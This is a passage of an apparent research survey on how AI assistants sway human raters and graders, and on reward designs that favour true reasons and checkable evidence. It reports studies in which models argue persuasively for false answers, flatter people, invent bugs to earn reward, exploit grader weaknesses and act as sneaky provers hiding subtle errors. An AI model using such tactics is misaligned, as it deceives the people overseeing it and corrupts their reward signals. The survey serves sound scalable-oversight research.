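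Several features of the experiment favoured exaggeration. The advice was more accurate than the average participant on every task, so pushing people toward it was likely to help. Without feedback, participants could not discover that the figures were inflated. None of the tasks involved experts. However, the display also pushed people toward the adviser when it was wrong. The researchers' model predicted that people would be most likely to move toward the advice when it was confident and wrong, because most of them had started with the right answer.

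Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead users and say such methods are not currently suitable for practical use. They also suggest viewing the display as a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means.

### When exaggeration backfires

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, got the opposite result. They asked 126 people to identify the city in each photograph from three choices, then to reconsider after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed.

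| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (honest) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

With the overconfident AI, the rate at which people accepted wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%. Only 26% of the people who used that AI noticed that it was overconfident.

The two experiments are compatible. Pushing people toward an adviser helps when the adviser is right more often than the people who disagree with it. For paintings, Vodrahalli and colleagues used an adviser that was right 90% of the time, while participants alone were right 64% of the time, so there was a lot to gain. They also fitted the exaggeration to how people had been using the advice. Li and colleagues used a weaker adviser and simply set its confidence ten points too high. A developer who exaggerates an assistant's confidence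 therefore has to know how accurate the assistant is and how much raters discount its advice, and both can change between kinds of question.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on practice questions. This time, 74% recognized the overconfidence. Participants accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, so their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Disclosure removed the effect of the exaggeration, but people still trusted the AI less than they would have trusted an honest adviser.

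People can also learn from experience to correct for exaggeration. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI's answer was right from its stated confidence alone, and found out immediately whether they had predicted correctly. They improved with overconfident and underconfident AIs, and even with one whose higher confidence meant lower accuracy. An assistant's inflated figures would gradually lose their effect on raters who get feedback like this, and the assistant might then gain by inflating them further. The same exaggeration would keep working on a frozen judge throughout training.

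### Tactics that work for either side

According to LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, Scott Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that is stronger in the hands of the side that is right. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) applies the distinction to AI persuasion. A symmetric tactic works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, while an asymmetric one works much better for truths.

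An assistant can add ten points to its stated confidence in a false claim as easily as in a true one, so overstating confidence is close to symmetric. A counterexample such as *n* = 6 is highly asymmetric, because nobody can produce a genuine one to a sound proof.

A symmetric tactic can still make raters more accurate if the assistant is usually right, but all of the improvement then comes from the assistant's knowledge. If a tactic convinces 90% of raters when a claim is true and 90% when it is false, a rater being convinced is no evidence for the claim.

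In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how well the same persuaders argued for right and wrong answers. They paid people to answer ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus for success. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

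| Persuader | Accuracy alone | With arguments for the right answer | With arguments for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Both models lowered accuracy by more percentage points when they argued for wrong answers than they raised it when they argued for right ones. But people working alone were already right most of the time, which left less room for improvement, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Assuming that few people moved away from the answer Claude argued for, its help corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and its deception spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. By that measure, Claude was about twice as effective when it argued for the truth, though its deception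 still often succeeded.

Confident wording may partly explain why Claude persuaded more people than the human persuaders did. The researchers examined five features of the messages together, and only the density of words such as "completely" and "totally" clearly helped to explain the difference. This analysis was exploratory and counted words without considering their context. Claude lost influence as the quiz went on, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before it had argued against a right answer that they stayed highly confident in, and 60.5% of the time afterwards.

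Jones and colleagues looked more closely at when truth has an advantage, telling AI systems which answer to argue for, as in the quiz. When people were unsure of their original answers, the AI changed their minds 76% of the time with a true answer and 82% with a false one, not a statistically significant difference. In a later experiment that used questions people felt sure about, the figures were 78% for true answers and 63% for false ones, a difference just short of significant. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, a much larger advantage for the truth than the AI showed.

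Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's track record gave no clue to whether it was now arguing for a true answer. They estimated that the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point when people started out 50% confident and 17 points when they started out 90% confident. Most of this came from people who were already right. The more confident they were, the harder it was to talk them out of the right answer, whereas confidence protected wrong answers much less. So the truth advantage depended largely on what people already knew, and truth seems to have almost no advantage when raters know little, which is when assistance matters most.

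It also depended on having a conversation. In another of their experiments, some participants received only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. Among those who got no feedback and initially disagreed, 25% adopted the answer when it was true and 32% when it was false. In full conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. For each participant, the AI was either always right or always wrong on these questions, so its general manner could have contributed to the difference. But the contrast with one-line messages suggests that truth helps only when people are given arguments they can test.

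Part of the truth advantage came from the AI conceding when it had to defend a false answer, which it did in 8.0% of conversations, compared with 1 in 1,467 when the answer was true. Without the conversations in which it conceded, the pooled advantage was no longer quite statistically significant, though its link with people's confidence remained. The newer of the two models, GPT-5, never conceded in 702 conversations. This accidental protection may disappear as models get better at following instructions.

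Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, the odds of persuading that person were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this doesn't prove that flattery caused the success. Flattery also requires no facts, and either side can use it.

### The case for using a bias, and what it costs

The best argument for exploiting a bias is that raters end up right more often. On questions about paintings, people who saw honest advice were right 75.5% of the time, although their adviser was right 90% of the time. If the questions had been medical, a bolder display could have spared some patients a misdiagnosis. No display is neutral, either, because a percentage, a position on a scale and the word "probably" each affect judgement differently, and a designer who ignores those effects still influences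 the reader.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice or a piece of information appears, without forbidding anything. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), object that exploiting flaws in people's decision-making reduces their control over their own deliberation, even when it benefits them. Neil Levy, in *Nudges in a Post-Truth World* (2017), defends "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. Thomas Grundmann goes further in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* (2021) and argues that people can gain knowledge from a nudge toward a true belief.

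Levy's defence applies to the bold type on the faulty line, because the bold type leads the rater to a reason. The defence is harder to extend to exaggerated confidence, which makes raters more responsive to the adviser, and so to evidence only as far as the adviser's confidence reflects it.

Exaggeration also weakens this link. With α = 1 and β = 1, an adviser that is 55% sure appears 77% sure, and one that is 80% sure appears 92% sure. Raters can no longer see that the first case is close to a coin toss. Jain and colleagues improved their fact-checking by handing sentences to people when the AI's confidence was 62% or less. A display that never shows less than 73% would never trigger that rule. Developers could use the unexaggerated figures to decide which cases need a second look, but raters would still form their own confidence from the exaggerated ones.

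People can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations increased confidence in an AI's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Seeing advice may not by itself weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a weaker link among people who had asked for advice, but not in a second study that tested the effect of exposure to advice.

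More persuasive explanations do not necessarily make people more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict students' results or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. Accuracy was about the same in every group. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw none, but in the explanation groups much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on reliance, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

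The other drawback is that skill at exploiting biases is useful to anyone. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained models to predict how people respond to an AI's recommendation and to an explanation showing how much each feature of the case supposedly counted. They then altered the explanations to steer people toward particular decisions. When they aimed for better decisions, people's performance improved on most of the four tasks. When they aimed for biased ones, such as judging that men had high incomes and women had low ones, decisions became significantly less fair. The biased explanations started as random numbers and only had to support the AI's recommendation overall, so they did not reflect its reasoning. People generally noticed nothing wrong with them.

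A well-meaning assistant has the same problem when it is mistaken. Suppose an assistant always argues for what it believes and is as persuasive as Claude was in Liu and colleagues' quiz. It would raise people's accuracy by about 9.5 percentage points on questions where it is right 90% of the time, and lower it by about 4.2 points where it is right only 40% of the time. If it were only as persuasive as the human persuaders, the gain would be 6.2 points and the loss 1.6. As with bare assertion, training mostly on questions the assistant usually gets right would favor the more persuasive assistant.

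## Bad arguments for true verdicts, and scoring the rater's reasons

An assistant can point to an imaginary fault in a program that really is faulty. If the rater rejects the program, the assistant gets the rater-accuracy reward whether it named the real fault or made one up. Several research groups have responded by rewarding the reasons along with the verdict, though so far mostly for models that judge without an assistant.

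### A bug that is not there

A short program is meant to check whether a year is a leap year. It returns "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4, which is wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The recorded verdict on the program is "flawed".

The assistant tells the rater that the program's leap-year test is reversed, so it treats 2024 as an ordinary year. The program actually handles 2024 correctly, but the rater believes the assistant and rejects the program, and the assistant gets a reward of 1.

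An argument is unsound if it has a false premise or its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but its conclusion can still be true. Rewarding rater accuracy therefore also rewards unsound arguments that persuade the rater of a true verdict. For example, an assistant that can tell faulty programs from good ones can earn the reward by reporting invented bugs only in the faulty ones, even if it doesn't know what is wrong with them.

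The rater's bad reason causes harm after the verdict. A programmer who trusted it would reverse a working test, and the program would then be wrong about almost every year except 1900 and others like it.

Such accidents are common when there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares solving mathematics problems with choosing the better of two answers. Models very rarely solved a mathematics problem by invalid reasoning, because bad reasoning can lead to so many wrong answers. When they had to choose between two answers, they often chose correctly but wrote a flawed critique. A rater who can only say "correct" or "flawed" also has just two options.

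*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch in advanced mathematics. Experts located and explained the errors in 888 model-written proofs, and models then judged the proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but its score fell to 55.1 when the scoring also considered its reasons. A rejection earned 1 if it identified all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it found the decisive error but was otherwise imperfect, and 0.5 if its reasons were poor. GPT-5.5's correct rejections therefore earned about 0.75 on average, which could mean that nearly all of them were slightly imperfect, or that half were perfect and half had poor reasons.

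### How often experts and models catch the bad argument

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built test material for this problem in *FindTheFlaws*. They point out that most research on scalable oversight measures whether a judge reaches the right verdict, and much less measures whether the judge has found the real fault. Their five data sets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or recorded what was wrong with it.

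The programming data include model-written arguments for and against proposed solutions to exercises. A model or human expert reads the exercise, a solution and an argument about it, decides whether the argument describes the solution's correctness accurately, and explains any problem with the argument. Another model then compares this explanation with one that an expert wrote earlier and decides whether they describe the same problem.

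The researchers made a separate test from arguments that, like the one about 2024, classify a program correctly but misidentify its errors. Every argument in this test was flawed, so they scored only the explanations.

| Arguments about programs | Best of eight models | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Broader set: judging whether the argument was accurate (F1 score, maximum 1) | 0.970 | 0.890 |
| Broader set: naming the argument's flaw | 76.8% | 59.6% |
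| Right verdict on the program, wrong error: naming the argument's flaw | 40.1% | 26.4% |

In reviewing common failures, Recchia and colleagues found that both models and human annotators often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right classification. They suggest that flaws are easier to find when an argument's final answer is wrong. This makes sense, because a reader who sees that the conclusion is wrong knows to look for a flaw. Someone who has read that a program is broken, then runs it and sees it work, will go back and look for the false step. But someone who runs the leap-year program on 1900 sees it fail, as the assistant said it would, and has little reason to try 2024.

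The experts also agreed poorly with one another. The human baseline measures how often one expert's explanation matched another's, so a low score can mean that they missed the flaw or described it differently. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be inherently ambiguous. Ambiguity could also explain some of the drop between the two sets, if it is harder to say what is wrong with an argument that reaches the right conclusion. The model that compared explanations may also have been biased toward some styles. The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

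Either explanation is a problem. If experts miss these flaws, ordinary raters will not protect themselves against unsound arguments for true verdicts. If experts mostly disagree about what the flaw is, a reward for naming the right one will be noisy.

The data also show that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how good its reasons are. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was about as good as two of the other models at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error.

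### Requiring a matching reason

The obvious repair is to reward the assistant only when the rater reaches the right verdict and also gives the right reason. Let *v* be the rater's verdict, *y* the recorded verdict, *r* the rater's stated reason and *e* the recorded error. The reward is

R = 1[*v* = *y*] × M(*r*, *e*),

where 1[*v* = *y*] is 1 if the verdicts agree and 0 otherwise, and M(*r*, *e*) is 1 if the reason matches the recorded error and 0 otherwise. A correct solution has no recorded error, so M is set to 1.

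The leap-year program's recorded error is counting 1900 and similar years as leap years. If the rater rejects the program because "it gets 1900 wrong", the assistant earns 1. If the rater says "it gets 2024 wrong", the assistant earns 0. The assistant also earns 0 if it merely asserts that the program is flawed, unless the rater finds the error unaided.

Besides the verdict, this reward requires somebody to record where the error in each flawed solution is, why it is an error and whether it is serious enough to justify rejection. One proof in Kong and colleagues' collection tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. It has a minor sign error in step 5, but its fatal error is in step 9, where it assumes without justification that a shortest curve exists. A rater who rejects the proof for its sign error has found a real mistake, but not one that invalidates the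 proof. Kong and colleagues therefore had experts with doctoral-level training read each proof as a whole instead of stopping at the first mistake. They had about 2,000 such annotations for training, including labels from their test collection.

Developers can get some of these labels more easily by inserting the errors themselves, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did with bugs in code. But the code might also contain a bug that nobody inserted.

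### Rewards for reasons that researchers have tried

Kong and colleagues used their graded scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 as a training reward, with 0 for a wrong verdict. On 94 proofs kept out of training, a model rewarded only for its verdicts correctly rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, while one also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. Accuracy on valid proofs was about the same (65.5% and 66.1%). The test was small, but it suggests that rewarding reasons can also improve verdicts.

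Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that they found the problem of the imaginary bug in their own training. Their verifier, a model that grades proofs, could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the errors. They therefore trained another model to check whether the errors existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The verifier's scores remained as accurate as before, and the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the quality ratings came from the same checking model that had helped set the reward.

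*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for the model's reasons, so a correct verdict with bad reasons gets little reward. The score is higher when the model puts reasons that agree with human ones near the top of its list.

In *EnGRICH* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the credit for reasons a bonus. They trained a judge to compare two answers to a request, write a critique and choose the better answer. Human critiques were available for only 12,000 of their 60,000 comparisons. From these, a helper model learned to list the key points that a good critique should cover, so it could produce similar lists for the other 48,000. Another model marked each key point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. With *m*, *u* and *k* as the numbers of points in these three groups, the score for the critique was

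*s* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*k*).

If a critique covers two points correctly, misses one and misstates one, *s* is 4/7, or about 0.57. The judge received 1 + λ*s* for the right verdict, where λ sets the size of the bonus, and 0 for the wrong one, however good its reasons. Li and colleagues wanted to prevent the judge from being rewarded for its reasons while neglecting the verdict.

When the researchers removed the bonus from the training of a 12-billion-parameter Google model, the share of right choices with unreliable critiques rose from 17.14% to 25.81%. A critique counted as unreliable if another model found too little agreement between its main argument and a human's. Accuracy on questions from the same collection fell by only about one percentage point, so accuracy alone would barely have revealed the increase in unreliable critiques.

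These rewards differ in what a judge earns for inventing a bug in a program that really is flawed:

| Reward | Right verdict, right reason | Right verdict, invented reason | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict match with the recorded error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kong and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shao and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 + λ | 1 | 0 |

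In all these experiments, the model that gave the verdict also wrote the reasons and received the reward. With an assistant, the reasons have to pass through a rater, which makes some objections to the repair more serious.

### Other valid reasons

A rater might reject the leap-year program because it gets 2100 wrong. This is the recorded error with a different example, so any competent grader should accept it. Scoring is harder when a rater finds a real bug that nobody recorded, because strict matching gives the assistant 0 even though it helped find the bug.

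Even well-informed graders can disagree about which error to record. Recchia and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, both the correct and the flawed solutions to difficult science questions. Its description of the first error matched the solution author's only 78.5% of the time.

A reasonable answer to this objection is to test whether the reason is valid instead of comparing it with a record. For programs, a computer can do much of this testing. If the rater says that the program classifies 2024 as a non-leap year, running it shows that the claim is false. If the rater reports an unrecorded bug, running the program on the relevant input can confirm it, as long as the correct output is known.

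Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, developed a method for reasons that nobody can test by running a program. It also trains a judge that compares two answers. The method splits the judge's reasoning into separate claims and scores three things:

- Soundness is whether the evidence supports each claim and each inference follows. A claim can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
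- Coverage is whether the reasoning deals with the important differences between the answers. Another model lists these differences without seeing the judge's reasoning or verdict.
- Decision support is whether the claims that survive checking are enough to justify the verdict, even if everything they leave open counts against it.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one cannot make up for failure on another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63.

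Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments of each comparison from two models. When all eight reached the right verdict, they trained the judge to prefer the best-supported judgment to the worst-supported one. A reward based only on verdicts would score all eight equally, so the judge could learn nothing from it in these cases, which made up about 3,000 of the 8,000 training comparisons. On one standard test of judges, the trained model's accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 73.5% for a model trained on the same data using only verdicts. On a harder test, the figures were 52.0% and 48.3%.

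### Persuading the grader

All of these methods rely on a model to grade the reasons. In *R-Align* (2026), for example, a second model decides whether the judge's reasoning captures the core of a reference explanation. If that model has weaknesses, training can exploit them, just as it exploits a rater's weaknesses under an approval reward.

Giving the grader an expert's account of the error makes its task much easier, because it only has to compare two explanations. Kong and colleagues found that their grader agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time when it had the expert annotations. That agreement is encouraging, but a model trained to score well with the grader may produce explanations that are harder to grade correctly.

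One protection is to evaluate the trained model on something the grader can't influence. Kong and colleagues' improvement from 67.3% to 72.1% meets this standard because it was measured by comparing the model's verdicts with those of experts. Shao and colleagues' reported rise from 0.85 to 0.96 does not, although their verifier may well have improved.

A vague reason can also get past a grader. "The program mishandles certain years" is true of the leap-year program, but it would fit almost any bug the program could have had. Kong and colleagues' grading instructions address this by requiring that a reason identify the same step as the expert, give essentially the same explanation, and be supported by the text of the proof.

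A rater could also list ten possible bugs, hoping one is real. Kong and colleagues do not give such a list full marks, because false claims lower the score. The formula in *EnGRICH* counts only the points on its grading list, so an invented fault that contradicts none of them does not lower the score. Developers can close both loopholes with stricter grading rules, but a grader can still make mistakes in applying them, and training will reward answers that exploit some of those mistakes.

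### Solutions with no error to name

When a program is correct, the rater has no error to name, so the strict reward requires only that the rater accept it. The assistant can still win that acceptance by citing three professors who don't exist. *AdvancedMathBench* has the same gap. GPT-5.5 scored 78.9 on valid proofs whether or not reasons counted toward the score.

The strict reward can also make the assistant too willing to vouch for solutions. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a program is flawed, and an even chance that it could name the error if there is one. If the rater follows its advice and repeats its reason, arguing for "flawed" earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 on average, while vouching for the program earns 0.40, so the assistant does better by recommending a program it believes is probably flawed. The plain rater-accuracy reward doesn't have this problem, because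 arguing for "flawed" would earn 0.60.

Partial credit reduces the distortion. If a right verdict with a wrong reason earns 0.5, as in Kong and colleagues' reward, arguing for "flawed" earns 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the assistant no longer gains by arguing that the program is correct. Their training shows no sign of a shift toward acceptance. But the invented bug about 2024 also earns half credit, so developers have to choose between tolerating some invention and discouraging honest suspicion.

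Comparison tasks could avoid this problem. If the rater sees a correct and a flawed version of the same program and has to say which is flawed and why, every item contains an error to name. *FindTheFlaws* already includes correct and flawed solutions to the same science questions. Nobody seems to have trained an assistant this way. Raters would also have to go back to judging single solutions after training, and their skill at spotting a difference between two versions might not carry over.

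### Checks for show

Rewarding the act of checking avoids the need to grade reasons. In *VeriCUA* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues made their judge's reward depend on whether it had inspected the computer or relied on screenshots alone:

| | No inspection | At least one inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.7 | −0.3 |

(A judge that reached no verdict received −1.0.) Inspecting therefore lowers the reward by 0.3 when the verdict is right and raises it by 0.4 when the verdict is wrong. If the judge is right with probability *p* without inspecting, its average reward is 1.7*p* − 0.7. If inspecting raises that probability to *p*′, the average reward is *p*′ − 0.3.

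When *p* is below about 57%, meaning the judge is close to guessing, an inspection raises the average reward even if it reveals nothing and leaves *p*′ equal to *p*. When *p* is above about 82%, even an inspection that guaranteed the right verdict would lower the average reward. A judge that is right 90% of the time averages 0.83 without inspecting and at most 0.70 with an inspection. This suits the researchers' aim of avoiding resource-intensive inspections, but it also discourages the judge from finding the one verdict in ten that it gets wrong.

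The trained judge's inspections were useful in practice. Its agreement with the recorded outcomes was 74.1% with no inspections allowed and 82.0% with up to two rounds. In 33 cases where the deciding evidence was missing from the screenshots, the trained judge directed 61.9% of its inspection steps toward relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4 with the same inspecting model. A useful inspection earns more reward than an empty one because it makes the verdict more likely to be right. This answers much of the objection for a judge that chooses its own checks and has no assistant to copy. However, when the judge later supplied rewards for training another agent, it tried to inspect in only 4.28% of cases.

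The judge also relied heavily on the inspecting model's report. Its instructions were to treat that model's assessment as the default and overrule it only when the evidence clearly contradicted it. So even when a real inspection took place, the judge could end up accepting the other model's assessment without checking it.

A human rater who is rewarded for opening the evidence can open it without reading it, so a record of what the rater found is more informative than a record that they looked. For the leap-year program, the rater could report what the program prints for 1900. But if the assistant has already stated that output, the rater can repeat it without running the program.

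### Reasons the rater has copied

The most serious objection to scoring reasons is that the rater can copy them from the assistant. Suppose the assistant writes, "The program treats 1900 as a leap year, and it wasn't." The rater rejects the program and repeats the sentence. The verdict is right, the reason matches the record and a test run would confirm it, so the assistant earns full reward even if the rater checked nothing.

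Even when raters copy everything, the repair gives the assistant a stronger incentive to find real errors. Suppose the assistant recognizes 98% of flawed programs but can name the real error in only 70%. On flawed programs, it earns 0.98 under the plain rater-accuracy reward and 0.70 under the strict one. By getting better at finding real errors, it can gain up to 0.30 under the strict reward, compared with 0.02 under the plain one. That may be enough for developers who mainly want assistants to give true reasons. Those reasons would also help programmers fix the code.

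But the rater has only switched from trusting the assistant's verdict to trusting its reasons. On later questions without recorded errors, the assistant will sometimes give a plausible but false reason, and a rater who has learned to repeat its reasons will repeat that one too. The low scores in *FindTheFlaws* suggest that even a careful reader may miss the false reason when the verdict is right.

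Asking the rater to use the reason makes copying harder. A rater who understands why the program fails for 1900 can also name 2100 as a failure and explain why 2000 is not one, while a rater who has only memorized "1900" can't. But an assistant trained on this reward would soon learn to include 2100 and 2000 in its message, which is another form of answer leakage. To prevent that, developers would have to choose the follow-up question after the assistant had sent its message and keep the assistant from answering it, or test the rater on new problems without the assistant.

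## Making the score depend on whether false claims would also succeed

Another fix is to test whether the assistant's methods would have worked equally well for a false claim, without considering the rater's reasons. Symmetric tactics such as invented endorsements would have, unlike genuine counterexamples. Scoring false claims alongside true ones can separate these methods even if the rater never explains a verdict.

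### Completeness and soundness

The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies two of the theory's terms to language models, completeness, which means that the prover can get true claims accepted, and soundness, which means that nobody can get a false claim accepted, however they argue. Neither people nor language models meet these standards perfectly, so researchers measure how often a rater accepts true claims and how often the same rater accepts false ones.

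A "claim" here is the verdict that a message argues for. Known-answer tasks include flawed solutions, but an assistant that knows the answers argues for the right verdict on those too, so all its claims are true. The rater-accuracy reward therefore measures only whether raters accept true claims (completeness), not whether they would reject false ones (soundness). A rater who believes everything the assistant writes gets every verdict right, even if they would have believed the opposite just as readily.

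An assistant sometimes argues for a false claim by mistake, and those items do test soundness. But a strong assistant rarely makes such mistakes, and the reward doesn't encourage it to find the most convincing case for a false claim.

### Scoring true and false claims together

Suppose a rater hears equally many true and false claims. Let *T* be the share of true claims that the rater accepts and *F* the share of false ones. Then

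accuracy = ½*T* + ½(1 − *F*) = ½ + ½(*T* − *F*).

A rater who accepts everything has *T* = *F* = 1 and is right half the time. Persuasion raises the score only if it works better for true claims than for false ones.

| Tactic | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Score on true claims only | Score on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident assertion | 90% | 85% | 0.90 | 0.525 |
| Checkable evidence | 85% | 20% | 0.85 | 0.825 |

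Assertion scores slightly higher than evidence if the score covers only true claims, but evidence scores much higher if it covers both true and false claims. The percentages are invented, but it is realistic for a tactic to work almost as well for false claims as for true ones. When people were unsure of their answers, the AI systems tested by Jones and colleagues changed those people's minds about as often with false answers as with true ones.

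With these figures, evidence scores higher than assertion once more than about 7% of the claims are false. At 10%, however, its lead is only 0.02 (0.845 against 0.825), so noisy verdicts could obscure it for a long time.

### Who argues the false side

An assistant rewarded for rater accuracy can't be relied on to argue for the false claims. If developers tell it to defend a flawed proof that *n* is divisible by 12 whenever *n*² is, it earns the reward only when the rater rejects the proof, so it does best by defending the proof too badly for anyone to believe. *F* then falls to nearly zero and the score looks excellent, whatever tactics the assistant uses for true claims.

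The false side therefore needs a party that is rewarded when the rater accepts a false claim. But adding this rival doesn't by itself change what the assistant learns. If the assistant can't affect how often the rival succeeds, *F* is a constant in the assistant's score, so the assistant still does best by maximizing *T*, which favours assertion.

The assistant's training or selection has to depend on the rival in some way. Developers can retrain the rater on the rival's successes, so that any trick the rival can use stops working for the assistant as well. They can also let the rival answer the assistant in front of the rater. Or they can use *F* only as a test, comparing several assistants or message formats and keeping the one with the largest gap between *T* and *F*.

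### Training a verifier against a sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues, working at OpenAI, took the retraining route. Their prover wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. One round of training ran as follows:

1. The researchers trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect, to score the correct ones higher.
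2. They gave the prover new problems and told it to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it.
4. The new solutions joined the training data for the next round's verifier.

Each solution's reward depended on how its verifier score compared with the average for its batch. A solution at or below the average received −1. A solution above the average received the difference as a reward if its correctness matched the prover's role, or as a penalty if it didn't.

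Suppose a confident tone gets the sneaky prover's wrong answers accepted. The next verifier's training data will contain many confident wrong answers, so confidence will no longer predict correctness, and the helpful prover will gain little from sounding confident. It will still gain from including worked steps that the sneaky prover can't imitate.

Later sneaky solutions had subtler flaws. One was for a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution adds up the rooms correctly but divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error, giving four gallons instead of three and a cost of $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

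Kirchner and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized version of the game, the verifier meets the two standards exactly when the game is at equilibrium. The verifier commits to a way of scoring, and each prover then responds as well as it can. At equilibrium the verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives. If a false solution could fool it, the sneaky prover would have submitted that solution, so none exists.

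The proof assumes provers that can write anything and always find their best response. It also doesn't specify how the verifier reaches its scores, so a verifier that could solve every problem alone would be complete and sound without reading the prover's reasoning.

### Whether people became more accurate

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to judge. They had 75 contractors make nearly 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. For comparison, they also trained a prover only to get correct answers. As that training went on, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round.

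By the end of training, however, people judged the helpful prover's solutions only about as well as they had judged the untrained model's. The prover had become much better at mathematics without its work becoming harder to judge. But it reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only on correct answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

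The evidence on soundness is worse for people. In a pilot study, ten contractors who had a minute per solution became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work as the rounds went on. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired. But a decline is to be expected, because each new verifier trained on the sneaky prover's latest tricks, while the contractors never found out whether they had judged correctly.

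Any scheme that depends on retraining the rater faces a serious difficulty when the rater is a person. Developers can train a new verifier every round, but they can't reset a person and train them on thousands of deceptive solutions. Human raters benefit only if arguments that hold up against a trained verifier also happen to be good arguments for people.

The method was also sensitive to its settings. It worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to follow. With a different reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions remained easy to tell apart by surface features. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the verifier learned to recognize the two styles instead of checking the mathematics.

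### Separating the answer from the explanation

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the tax by splitting the prover's job between two models. They trained a solver only to get answers right, then froze it. The other model, the translator, rewrote each solution in a form that a verifier could check.

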